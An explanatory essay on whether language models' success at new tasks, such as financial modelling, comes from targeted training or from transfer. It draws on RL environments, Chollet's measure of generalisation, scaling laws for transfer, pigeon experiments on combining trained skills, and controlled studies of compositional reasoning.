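# Explicit Training or Generalisation: How to Explain AI Success on Novel Tasks

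## How language models are trained, and the two explanations of their success

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, write code or do office work. These models often succeed at tasks that appear new to them, and researchers have two explanations. The targeted-training view is that a model does well at a task because its developer paid for expensive training on that task or closely related ones. The transfer view is that training on some tasks also makes a model able to do others it wasn't trained on.

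Both explanations seem plausible for AI success in financial modelling. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported a mean score of 87.3% on an internal test of spreadsheet work that a junior investment banker might do, compared with 68.4% for the earlier GPT-5.2.

One explanation for the improvement in financial modelling is that OpenAI paid for training aimed at it. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that the company had more than 100 former investment bankers helping to train its AI to build financial models. OpenAI also says that it put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents in GPT-5.4. The other explanation is that the model became better at reasoning, coding and using software, and that its financial modelling improved along with its other skills. On GDPval, a test of work from 44 occupations,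 GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, against 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's other figures give some support to both explanations. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, had already scored 79.3% on the banking test, which looks like transfer from programming. But on FinanceAgent, a different finance benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 56.0%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 59.5%. That is roughly what one would expect if the extra training had covered spreadsheets rather than finance. Both readings are guesses, because OpenAI has not said which tasks it trained any of these models on.

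### The stages of training

Developers begin with pre-training. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows a little more likely. A model that has captured how balance sheets work will predict an accounting textbook better than one that has not, so pre-training can teach accounting without anyone setting it as a subject.

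All training after this stage is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts text, but the text is now chosen examples of good answers. For financial modelling, an example might be a banker's request followed by the steps that produce the finished workbook. The model learns to imitate those steps.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by practising rather than imitating. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the model receives a problem and writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. Training then makes similar reasoning more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought this method to prominence. Maths and coding came first because a computer can check the results cheaply, by comparing a number or running a program's tests. Human graders would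 have been slower and cost far more.

Models train for practical work in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tools and an automatic grader. Most of the environments that leading developers use are secret, but *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet environment in full. The tasks come from threads on a public Excel help forum where users attached a workbook and asked for help with it. A coding agent used the replies to produce a correct finished workbook for each request. After filtering, 18,855 threads yielded 5,928 tasks.

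During training, the model receives the original workbook and the request. It has tools for finding cells, filling in formulas, deleting rows and running Python code, all connected to a real copy of Microsoft Excel. When it finishes, the grader opens the edited workbook, recalculates it and compares the relevant cells with those in the correct version. If they all match, the model gets the reward. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring ones.

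This comparison only works if some attempts succeed. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, heard that developers want a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, before they train on a task. RL therefore strengthens what the model can already do occasionally, so even a skill that a developer has deliberately trained depends partly on pre-training or earlier fine-tuning.

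A model's scores can also rise without training, through improvements to its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Chi and colleagues report that a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, went from 12.0% to 23.4% on a public test called SpreadsheetBench. Better instructions and tools added 7.3 percentage points before any RL took place, and RL added the other 4.1.

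### Four degrees of "trained for"

People can mean at least four different things when they say that a developer trained a model for a task. Financial modelling can illustrate each one.

The exact test question may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. SpreadsheetBench, for example, took its 912 tasks from online forums, so a model's pre-training text could have included both the requests and the solutions that other users posted. A high score would then be weak evidence that the model can build anything for a new client.

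Or the model may have practised the same type of task with different particulars. The project El Chmouri describes, code-named Mercury, seems designed for this. Contractors earned $150 an hour to write requests and build the matching Excel models for restructurings, public offerings and other transactions. OpenAI expected each contractor to produce about one Excel model a week, formatted to industry norms, including italics on percentages. After a reviewer's corrections, the work went into OpenAI's systems. If a language model learned from hundreds of such examples, a new restructuring would differ from them only in its details. It is not publicly known whether GPT-5.4 learned from them, and OpenAI says it uses outside experts both to improve and to evaluate its models.

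A third possibility is that training covered the component skills but never the whole job. The model might have practised formulas and pivot tables, and read about debt schedules, without ever building a complete financial model. An experiment by Chi and colleagues comes close to this. They trained a model on general requests from the Excel forum, then tested it on 1,660 professional tasks, including valuing a company against its peers and estimating possible investment losses. Success on beginners' finance tasks rose from 15.6% to 29.3%, and on advanced ones from 8.1% to 19.3%. On the 89 real estate tasks it stayed at 1.1%, or about one task. Those tasks may have been too hard for such a small model.

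Finally, the developer may have trained only broad ability. Suppose a language model's pre-training data covered finance, but all its RL was on maths and code. According to Toner, models seem to have learned from such RL to go back after a mistake and to break a problem into smaller pieces. If the model could combine these habits with what it learned about finance in pre-training to produce a sound financial model, that would be transfer on almost any definition.

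Much of the disagreement is about the cases in between. If a model practised spreadsheet operations and then succeeded at company valuation, one person might say that it generalised and another that its developer had trained it for the task, even if they agreed on every fact about the training. A leading model may well have had all four kinds of training, in which case the question is how much each contributed.

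### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Reading the training data would be the obvious way to decide between the two explanations, but leading developers do not publish it. Chi and colleagues note that the large laboratories' spreadsheet agents rely on closed training pipelines and internal tests. OpenAI's banking benchmark is one of these tests, so outsiders cannot inspect its questions either.

The details developers do disclose are often too vague to show which explanation is right. Toner gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had used RL on new browsing datasets made for research. This could mean a very large amount of practice at browsing, which would fit the targeted-training view, or a small amount added to a model that had already learned to reason from maths and code, which would be closer to transfer. Toner says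 she is not sure which it was.

Barber and Denain report that companies selling RL environments often have limited knowledge of how their customers use them. A customer can use the same simulated spreadsheet for RL, to generate examples for a model to imitate, or only to test a model. Developers also build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

### The two views, strong and moderate

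Dwarkesh (2025), a podcaster, states the targeted-training view forcefully in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel, and he infers from the laboratories' investment in this training that they expect little transfer. He argues that humans don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark gains partly to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and answers aimed at the abilities the benchmarks test. In its strongest form, the view is that a model's abilities extend little further than the tasks it was deliberately trained on.

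The strong transfer view is that practice in a few subjects can build reasoning that works nearly everywhere. On this view, a developer could keep scaling up training on maths and code, where grading is easy, and the model would perform well elsewhere without separate training. Toner reports that many people in machine learning expect something close to this, although they usually also expect automatic grading to spread to more subjects.

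A result from May 2026 shows both the appeal of the transfer view and the difficulty of proving it. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum grows only barely faster than n itself, but the model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows substantially faster. OpenAI said that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics, and argued that the same abilities would be useful in fields such as biology and engineering.

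The model cannot have memorised a published solution, since there was none. But a model "not trained specifically for mathematics" may still have been trained on it, and maths problems have been common in RL for reasoning models since o1. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* adds that the mathematical tools in the proof already existed, though their use on this problem appears to be new. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who commented on the proof for OpenAI, said that very similar ideas were in the literature and that the model had not credited them. On this evidence, the success goes well beyond any single training example, but we can infer little from it about transfer from mathematics to another field.

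More moderate positions differ mainly over how far the benefits of training extend. Someone who leans towards targeted training can accept that practice helps with similar tasks but doubt that it helps much with others. One founder told Barber and Denain in an interview that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. On the other side, Mehta (2026) claims in *Corecraft* that training in one realistic simulation of customer support produced abilities that generalise beyond the training tasks.

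Toner's guess lies in the middle. She expects developers to find ways to automate grading in some more subjects. She also expects the resulting models to transfer well enough that hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples will suffice in many others. She is unsure how broad each set of examples could be. One set might cover everything a personal assistant does, or booking a flight and scheduling a meeting might each need a separate set.

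### What turns on the answer

One consequence is the cost of automating jobs. Dwarkesh recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Dwarkesh objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job is full of such small judgements, so training a model separately for each would not be worth the money. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single RL task at $200 to $2,000, so a thousand tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million. That cost is trivial if the tasks improve a model across a whole profession, but prohibitive if each new employer needs another thousand.

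Models still fall short in finance. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested them on 21 complete private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the grading criteria in November 2026. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found important evidence and then failed to act on it. If the targeted-training view is right, fixing this may require expensive practice at choosing inputs and acting on evidence in finance tasks, whereas if transfer is strong, better reasoning learned elsewhere should fix much of it.

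Forecasts of AI progress depend on the same question. Toner argues that rapid progress will continue only if automatic grading spreads to many more subjects or the gains from graded subjects spill over widely. If there is little spillover, forecasters would have to check each field of the economy for good graders and for someone willing to pay for the tasks. A rising benchmark score would be weak evidence about work the benchmark does not cover. If there is a lot of spillover, progress in maths and code would be an early sign of progress in most other fields.

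Models may also acquire abilities that nobody planned. If targeted training explains most successes, a developer's list of training tasks is a reasonable guide to what its model can do, including anything dangerous. If transfer explains more of them, the developer also has to test for skills it never tried to produce. Toner notes that researchers cannot yet predict how far performance on one task will carry over to another. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models under RL "spontaneously develop strategies" for solving problems, such as working through intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025). His examples come from maths and code puzzles that the models did practise, so they show models developing an unplanned method of solving problems rather than competence in a new subject.

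## What each explanation predicts

Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data mostly have to judge it by its scores. The computer scientist François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a score alone cannot show how well a system generalises, because developers can raise the score by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it more training data. Neither method makes the system any better at tasks its developers did not prepare it for.

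Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could probably learn other things too. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were useless for anything except similar board games, although many people in the 1970s had assumed that a chess program would also need general abilities.

Deep Blue's skill came from knowledge that its programmers wrote into it. To show that data can also produce skill, Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it encounters with the right response. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that response. With unlimited examples, the program could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations than when it started.

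Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were not very different from this program. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play and could beat top professionals. Within days of its release to the public, weaker players found strategies that beat it reliably. It also could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet allowed that later systems might generalise better, but said that high scores alone would not prove it.

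François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems reach the same score on an unfamiliar task but one needed a hundred times more practice, that one is less intelligent by this measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, doubts that our intuitive idea of intelligence reduces to this efficiency. That objection matters less here because we can ask where a model's skill came from without settling what intelligence is.

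### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet distinguishes four grades of generalisation:

- **Absent:** nothing the system meets can be new. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game is an example.
- **Local:** the system handles new cases of a familiar task, as when an image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs labels another one correctly.
- **Broad:** the system copes with a whole category of related tasks, including situations its creators did not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
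- **Extreme:** the system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met before. Chollet's only examples are humans and possibly other intelligent animals.

A language model trained on hundreds of company restructuring tasks would show local generalisation if it handled a new one. To show broad generalisation, it would have to handle whatever a bank might ask of a junior employee, including requests its developer did not anticipate.

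Chollet also classifies generalisation by who finds the task new. "System-centric" generalisation means handling situations that the system has not met. "Developer-aware" generalisation means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans knew how such puzzles worked and had written the method into the code. Chollet thinks that in such cases the developer, not the program, solves the test.

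An expert who studies a benchmark and then writes training tasks for a language model is in much the same position as Evans. The people who trained the model know the type of question in the benchmark, even if every question is new to the model. Combining many tasks in one benchmark does not solve this problem, since developers can prepare for each task. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles partly to test whether a system could handle tasks that neither it nor its developer had seen.

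He also gives a formula for how much generalisation a task requires. In a simplified notation, it is

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{train})}{H(S)}$$

Here $S$ is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and $S_{train}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. $H(S)$ is the length of the shortest description of $S$, and $H(S \mid S_{train})$ is that length when $S_{train}$ is already known. The difficulty is zero if the training solution also passes the test, and one if the training solution is no help.

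For example, suppose the training data is two numbers, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the test is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A longer program that stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The developer-aware version of the formula also accounts for what the system contained before training.

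Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and outsiders do not have the training examples. Still, the formula shows that how difficult it is to generalise to a task depends on what the model was trained on.

### How much related training is worth

Researchers can measure the value of related training if they control what a model is trained on. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, using English text and Python code. They trained some models only on Python and others on English first and then Python, varying model size and the amount of code. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen Python code.

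For each model that had started with English, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They called this the "effective data transferred", and found that it followed a simple formula:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

- $D_T$ is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- $D_F$ is the amount of Python the model did train on, also in characters.
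- $N$ is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, leaving out those that represent its vocabulary and the positions of words.
- $k$ is a constant that sets the overall amount of transfer.
- $\alpha$ controls how quickly $D_T$ grows with the amount of Python.
- $\beta$ controls how quickly $D_T$ grows with the size of the model.

For transfer from English to Python, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python. The English was worth roughly a thousand times that much additional Python. The formula gives a multiple closer to 500 here, so it is only a rough guide.

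Because $\alpha$ is far below one, English helps most when Python is scarce. Using ten times as much Python multiplies the effective data transferred by only about 1.5, while making the model ten times larger multiplies it by about 2.4, so a larger model benefits more from the same English text. A larger model might therefore need much less practice at a skill that a small model could learn only through direct practice.

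The formula stops working well when there is plenty of Python training data, and small models then did worse if they had started with English. Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and did not test reinforcement learning, so we cannot use their numbers to estimate how much maths training helps with finance.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a related example is always worth 0.01 of a direct one. A model trained on 10,000 related examples then has the equivalent of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 direct examples. It should get the same score as an otherwise identical model trained only on 100 direct examples, even though the first learned by transfer and the second by targeted training. A model trained on 5,000 related examples and 50 direct ones should match them both.

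The researchers can distinguish these histories only by varying the training, not by examining the score. If they retrain the models without the related examples, the first model will lose the skill and the second will keep it.

Hernandez and colleagues faced this problem in practice. After training only on "English" text, their larger models could predict some Python, about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. The models might have transferred what they learned from English, or the text might have contained some unnoticed Python. To find out, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. Instead, it rose by a factor of 4.5, which means that each added character was worth about 3.5 characters to a model trained on Python alone. They concluded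 that most of the original effect was transfer, though the result does not rule out a little hidden Python.

Outsiders can rarely remove anything from a model's training, but they can add to it if the weights are public. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that had further training in mathematical reasoning and whose reported scores were 27.07% higher on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model with RL on the test itself. They started with a single question and its answer, then used questions without answers and rewarded an attempt when it agreed with the majority of the model's attempts at the same question.

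The gap almost disappeared. This suggests that most of the extra training had made the models more familiar with this kind of test rather than better at reasoning. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output and kept its lead. Training on test questions could inflate scores, but when Wang and Heckel held back half of one test, the models did nearly as well on that half. The experiment doesn't show where the original model's mathematical ability came from.

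*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found something similar on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Newer models appeared to score higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for training on the test task.

### How much a success should change our minds

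When nobody can vary the training, the most useful results are those that one explanation makes much more likely than the other. Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change our minds. All the probabilities in this example are made up for illustration.

Suppose we start at even odds on whether targeted training or transfer explains most of a model's successes, and the model then does well on a famous benchmark. Its developer had every reason to train for the benchmark, so we might put the probability of success at 0.9 under targeted training. A model with strong transfer would probably do well too, so we put it at 0.7 under transfer. The probability that targeted training is the better explanation is now

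$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56$$

The success has moved us only from 50% to 56%.

Now suppose instead that the model succeeds at an obscure new task. Without training for it, success would be unlikely on the targeted-training view, say 0.1. Under transfer it might be 0.6. The probability of transfer becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

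So we can learn more from one success on an obscure task than from several on famous benchmarks. But this depends heavily on the task being new to the developer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer secretly trained on something very similar, in which case the probability of success was 0.9. The overall probability of success under targeted training is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the same success raises the probability of transfer to only 64%.

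Selective reporting can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose someone tries a model on 20 obscure tasks and reports only one success. Even with a 10% chance of success on each task, and assuming the tasks are independent, the model would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That report would raise the probability of transfer only to about 53%.

Failures also need careful interpretation. With the original numbers, failing the obscure task would reduce the probability of transfer to 31%, but a model can fail because it does not understand what the test requires. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first on a test of clinical diagnosis, then reached accuracy comparable to human doctors after the same short course of RL, so the initial scores had greatly underestimated what the models could do.

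### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations lead to different expectations about four things that researchers can observe, at least in principle.

| | If targeted training explains most successes | If transfer explains most successes |
|---|---|---|
| Near variants of a trained task | Scores fall quickly as the task moves away from what the model practised | Scores hold up while the underlying reasoning stays the same |
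| Domains without training | Little or no gain | Clear gains, especially where the domains share skills |
| Amount of direct training data | Performance depends heavily on it | A few examples are often enough |
| Cost of each new skill | The hundredth skill costs about as much as the first | Each new skill tends to cost less |

Near variants, such as the same question with different names and numbers, are the easiest to test. If a model fails them, it probably memorised the original. Passing rules out memorisation but not extensive practice on the same type of question. Even Chollet's program that looks up similar situations would pass if the variant were close enough. A series of increasingly different variants is more informative because it shows how quickly the score falls.

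Gains in untrained domains would be stronger evidence for transfer, provided we know the domains were untrained. A new model that improves at law, medicine and accounting at once may have become better at reasoning in general, or its developer may have paid for training in all three. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and a new model usually also differs from the previous one in its pre-training and harness.

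We can distinguish the explanations more clearly by the amount of direct data. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with a small, fixed amount of Python data, models trained only on Python stopped improving as they got larger, while models first trained on English continued to improve. If transfer is strong, a developer should be able to improve performance on a task without collecting more examples of it.

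In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) tried to measure how far pre-training can replace training on the task itself. He took versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned them on five datasets. He then estimated a "transfer gap" for each dataset, which indicates how much error examples of the task could still remove after unlimited pre-training. A developer can rely on more pre-training when the gap is small, but collecting examples of the task is a better use of money when it is large.

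The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies set in a fictional universe, so pre-training prepared the models much better for the papers. But the gap was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, which surprised Barnett. He attributes this to the genome containing little that a model could learn. A small gap can therefore mean that no kind of training would help much. Barnett warns that his models were too small and his datasets too few for firm conclusions about automating jobs.

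The more data a new skill needs, the more it costs to train. Suppose an RL task costs $1,000, which is within the range Barber and Denain heard, and each skill needs 1,000 tasks. Without transfer, training a model in 50 skills would cost $50 million. If learning the first skill meant that each of the others needed only 100 tasks, the total would be $5.9 million.

Developers might still do a lot of direct training even if transfer is strong. Hernandez and colleagues found a great deal of transfer from English to Python, and more when they added other programming languages to the pre-training, but they concluded that training on Python itself was much better where possible. A company that wants the best possible spreadsheet model may pay for spreadsheet tasks even if it could have built a decent model without them.

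### How either view can become untestable

Neither view predicts anything if its supporters can redefine their terms after seeing the results. Supporters of the targeted-training view can do this by stretching what counts as "similar" training. If a model succeeds at company valuation, they can point to its practice with spreadsheets. If it had none, they can point to maths problems, or else to the pre-training text, which almost certainly mentioned companies. No success could then count against the view. By the same standard, a mathematician who proves a new theorem has only done what she trained for, because she had read other proofs.

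People can use "transfer" just as loosely. Every unseen test question is new in some respect, so someone could count every correct answer as transfer, but nobody in this dispute denies that models can answer new questions of a familiar type. When a model fails, a supporter of transfer can say that the task was too different, or that the model had the ability but the test didn't bring it out. Wang and Heckel's results on clinical diagnosis show that the second excuse is sometimes correct. Anyone who offers it should test it, for example by checking whether brief practice with the format removes the failure.

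Researchers can avoid this by making the prediction specific before running the test. For example, someone could predict that RL on maths and code alone, with no spreadsheet tasks, will raise a model's score on a particular spreadsheet test by at least ten percentage points. They would need to say in advance which training tasks count as spreadsheet tasks. The prediction would then fail if the score rose by only one point, while a gain of 15 points would be hard to explain as targeted training.

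A measure of similarity that does not depend on intuition would also help. Hernandez and colleagues suggest using $\alpha$ from their formula, where a lower value means that the training is closer to the target. It fell from 0.18 to 0.096 when they replaced half of the English with code in languages other than Python, which fits the intuition that other code is closer to Python than English is. The measure can differ by direction, so English could be a better preparation for Python than Python is for English. But estimating $\alpha$ requires training many models, and outsiders cannot do that with a leading developer's data.

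### Trained parts in a new combination

Sometimes both explanations are right about the same success, as an experiment with pigeons shows. In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a chimpanzee that wanted a banana hanging out of reach. After pacing for several minutes, it suddenly moved a box towards the banana, climbed up and pulled it down. His observations started a long argument over whether animals could solve problems by insight. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave a version of this problem to 11 pigeons whose training they controlled.

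They taught some of the birds to push a small box towards a green spot placed at different points along the wall. Separately, they taught the same birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also left each bird alone with the banana until the bird gave up flying and jumping at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was there.

For the test, the researchers hung the banana out of reach, put the box somewhere else and removed the green spot. Each of the first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana. The bird stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked the banana. A fourth bird also solved the problem, but only after the researchers dimmed the bright filming lights.

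Other birds had different training, and this is what makes the experiment so useful:

- Two birds learned to climb and peck but not to push. Neither of them pushed the box.
- Two learned to climb, peck and push, but not to push towards a target. They pushed the box around aimlessly, although one happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes, and then climbed up and pecked the banana.
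- Two learned to peck but not to climb. They failed even when the box was already under the banana.
- One learned all the skills but had not given up flying at the banana. It tried that for several minutes before solving the problem in about seven.

The comparison shows that the birds needed training in each part of the solution, and that they put the parts together in a way nobody had taught them. The groups were very small, but the differences between them were large. Without the comparison, someone might have credited the successful birds with insight, or pointed to the weeks of training and said that the researchers had taught them the answer.

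Epstein and colleagues thought the birds stopped pushing the box when it was under the banana because a box under a banana was already their signal to climb. They could not fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana in the first place. Birds that had learned to push the box towards the spot pushed it towards the banana only after they had also learned to peck the banana. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) describes a later experiment in which the box was behind a door, and a pigeon that had separately learned to open doors combined all four skills.

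Language models do not always combine skills this readily. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models practised single insertions or deletions, while others practised sequences that mixed the two. Practising single steps led to little or no improvement on the mixed sequences. To improve on these, the models had to practise switching between the two skills and using the result of each step in the next.

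That practice does not have to include the exact combination in the test. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Later RL could help the models learn the missing combination, and what they learned about combining functions carried over to new settings.

The component skills matter too. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model trained to imitate examples of combined skills scored 10.46% on combinations it had not seen. The same type of model scored 36.93% when it learned the component skills first and then trained with RL.

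## Experiments in which the training is known

Epstein and colleagues could explain what their pigeons did because they had controlled what each bird learned. Researchers can do much the same with language models by training one from scratch on data they made themselves or by giving an existing model extra training in one subject. When they train a model from scratch, they know everything it was trained on, but the model is usually tiny and its tasks are artificial. Existing models can do more useful things, but outsiders rarely know everything that went into their pre-training.

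### Models trained from scratch

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on letter puzzles built from two kinds of operation. A "shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. A "rotation" moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

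In one experiment, models were trained on three of the four possible combinations: two shifts, a shift then a rotation, and a rotation then a shift. They solved every puzzle of these types. On puzzles that required two rotations, only 0.01% of their solutions were entirely right, even though their training had included rotation in both positions. They solved none of the puzzles that included an operation missing from their training.

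When tested on two rotations, the models always produced the right intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong final answer, because they followed the most similar combination from their training. Other models were trained only on a shift followed by a rotation, then tested on the reverse order. Their intermediate strings were always wrong, but their final answers were always right. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer, so a model could apply them in the order it was trained on and still produce the right final string.

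Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. But the models quickly learned the new combinations from fine-tuning data in which only about 0.015% of the examples were of the missing type. They did need direct examples, as the targeted-training view predicts, but so few that supplying them would be trivial.

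Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that error depends on how far the test differs from the training:

$$R_{test} \le \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{test}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat{R}_{train}$ is the average error on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on an example. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test problems differ. It is zero when they come from the same distribution and one when they do not overlap. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

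This is only an upper bound on the error. Two rotations never occurred in the training, so $\Delta$ is one and the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible error. The bound is therefore consistent with both perfect transfer and total failure, and the case that models are brittle rests on the experiments.

The puzzles may also have made transfer unusually hard. With only three combinations to learn, a model could do perfectly in training by learning three separate procedures, so it did not need to learn rotation as a reusable part. The models that Yuan and colleagues taught to combine functions had first learned each function separately. However, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on their puzzles, so the brittleness is not limited to very small models.

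Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used arithmetic stories, which are closer to ordinary problems. A story might describe the animals in several zoos, with a question about a total that takes six additions and subtractions to work out. They could set the number of operations exactly, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

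They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems that needed two to ten operations. They then trained the models with RL on 200,000 further problems, and varied how hard these were. For each test, they measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 128 attempts did.

On problems of two to ten operations, RL raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but not the chance that at least one of 128 would. It had made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could rarely solve, improved their performance on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which they had never practised. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rose by as much as 42%. RL on problems that were far too hard for the models did not produce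 these gains, which fits what Barber and Denain heard about RL needing some attempts to succeed.

Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Some tested ordinary maths and code, which pre-training covers well, and found no gain from RL once the model had many attempts, while others found large gains on unfamiliar synthetic tasks.

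In another experiment, the researchers varied how many of a model's pre-training problems used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The model was pre-trained on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in the other. It then had RL in both settings, at every level of difficulty. RL failed in the second setting if that setting had made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%. At 1%, the model could learn to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

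Half of the RL took place in the second setting, so this is not transfer to a setting the model never practised. The researchers withheld only earlier exposure to the second setting. The experiment shows that direct practice can fail when a model has too little to build on, and that simple examples can be enough of a foundation if the model has learned complicated reasoning elsewhere. Many professional subjects probably make up far less than 1% of a frontier model's pre-training text, but the absolute amount may be larger than the 100 million tokens that 1% came to here, out of 10 billion. The experiment does not show whether the share or the amount matters.

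### Extra training in one subject

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, first studied 18 open models that their developers had trained with RL on disclosed data. They compared each model with the model it was made from, on 16 tests of maths, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. DeepScaleR, a small model trained with RL on maths, gained 5.1 percentage points in maths and 1.7 points in the other subjects. Across all 18 models, accuracy rose on average by 2.87 points in the subjects covered by their RL and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects.

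The models varied widely around these averages. One coding model gained 30 points in code and lost 23 elsewhere. Six of the 18, including DeepScaleR, made statistically significant gains outside their training subjects. Eight got worse even in the subjects they were trained on, so they had no gain to transfer. The developers used different data, algorithms and settings, so it is hard to say what caused these differences.

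For this reason, Hu and colleagues also trained three models themselves. Each started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and then had RL on 40,000 problems from one domain (maths, code or knowledge-heavy subjects). None improved significantly outside its own domain.

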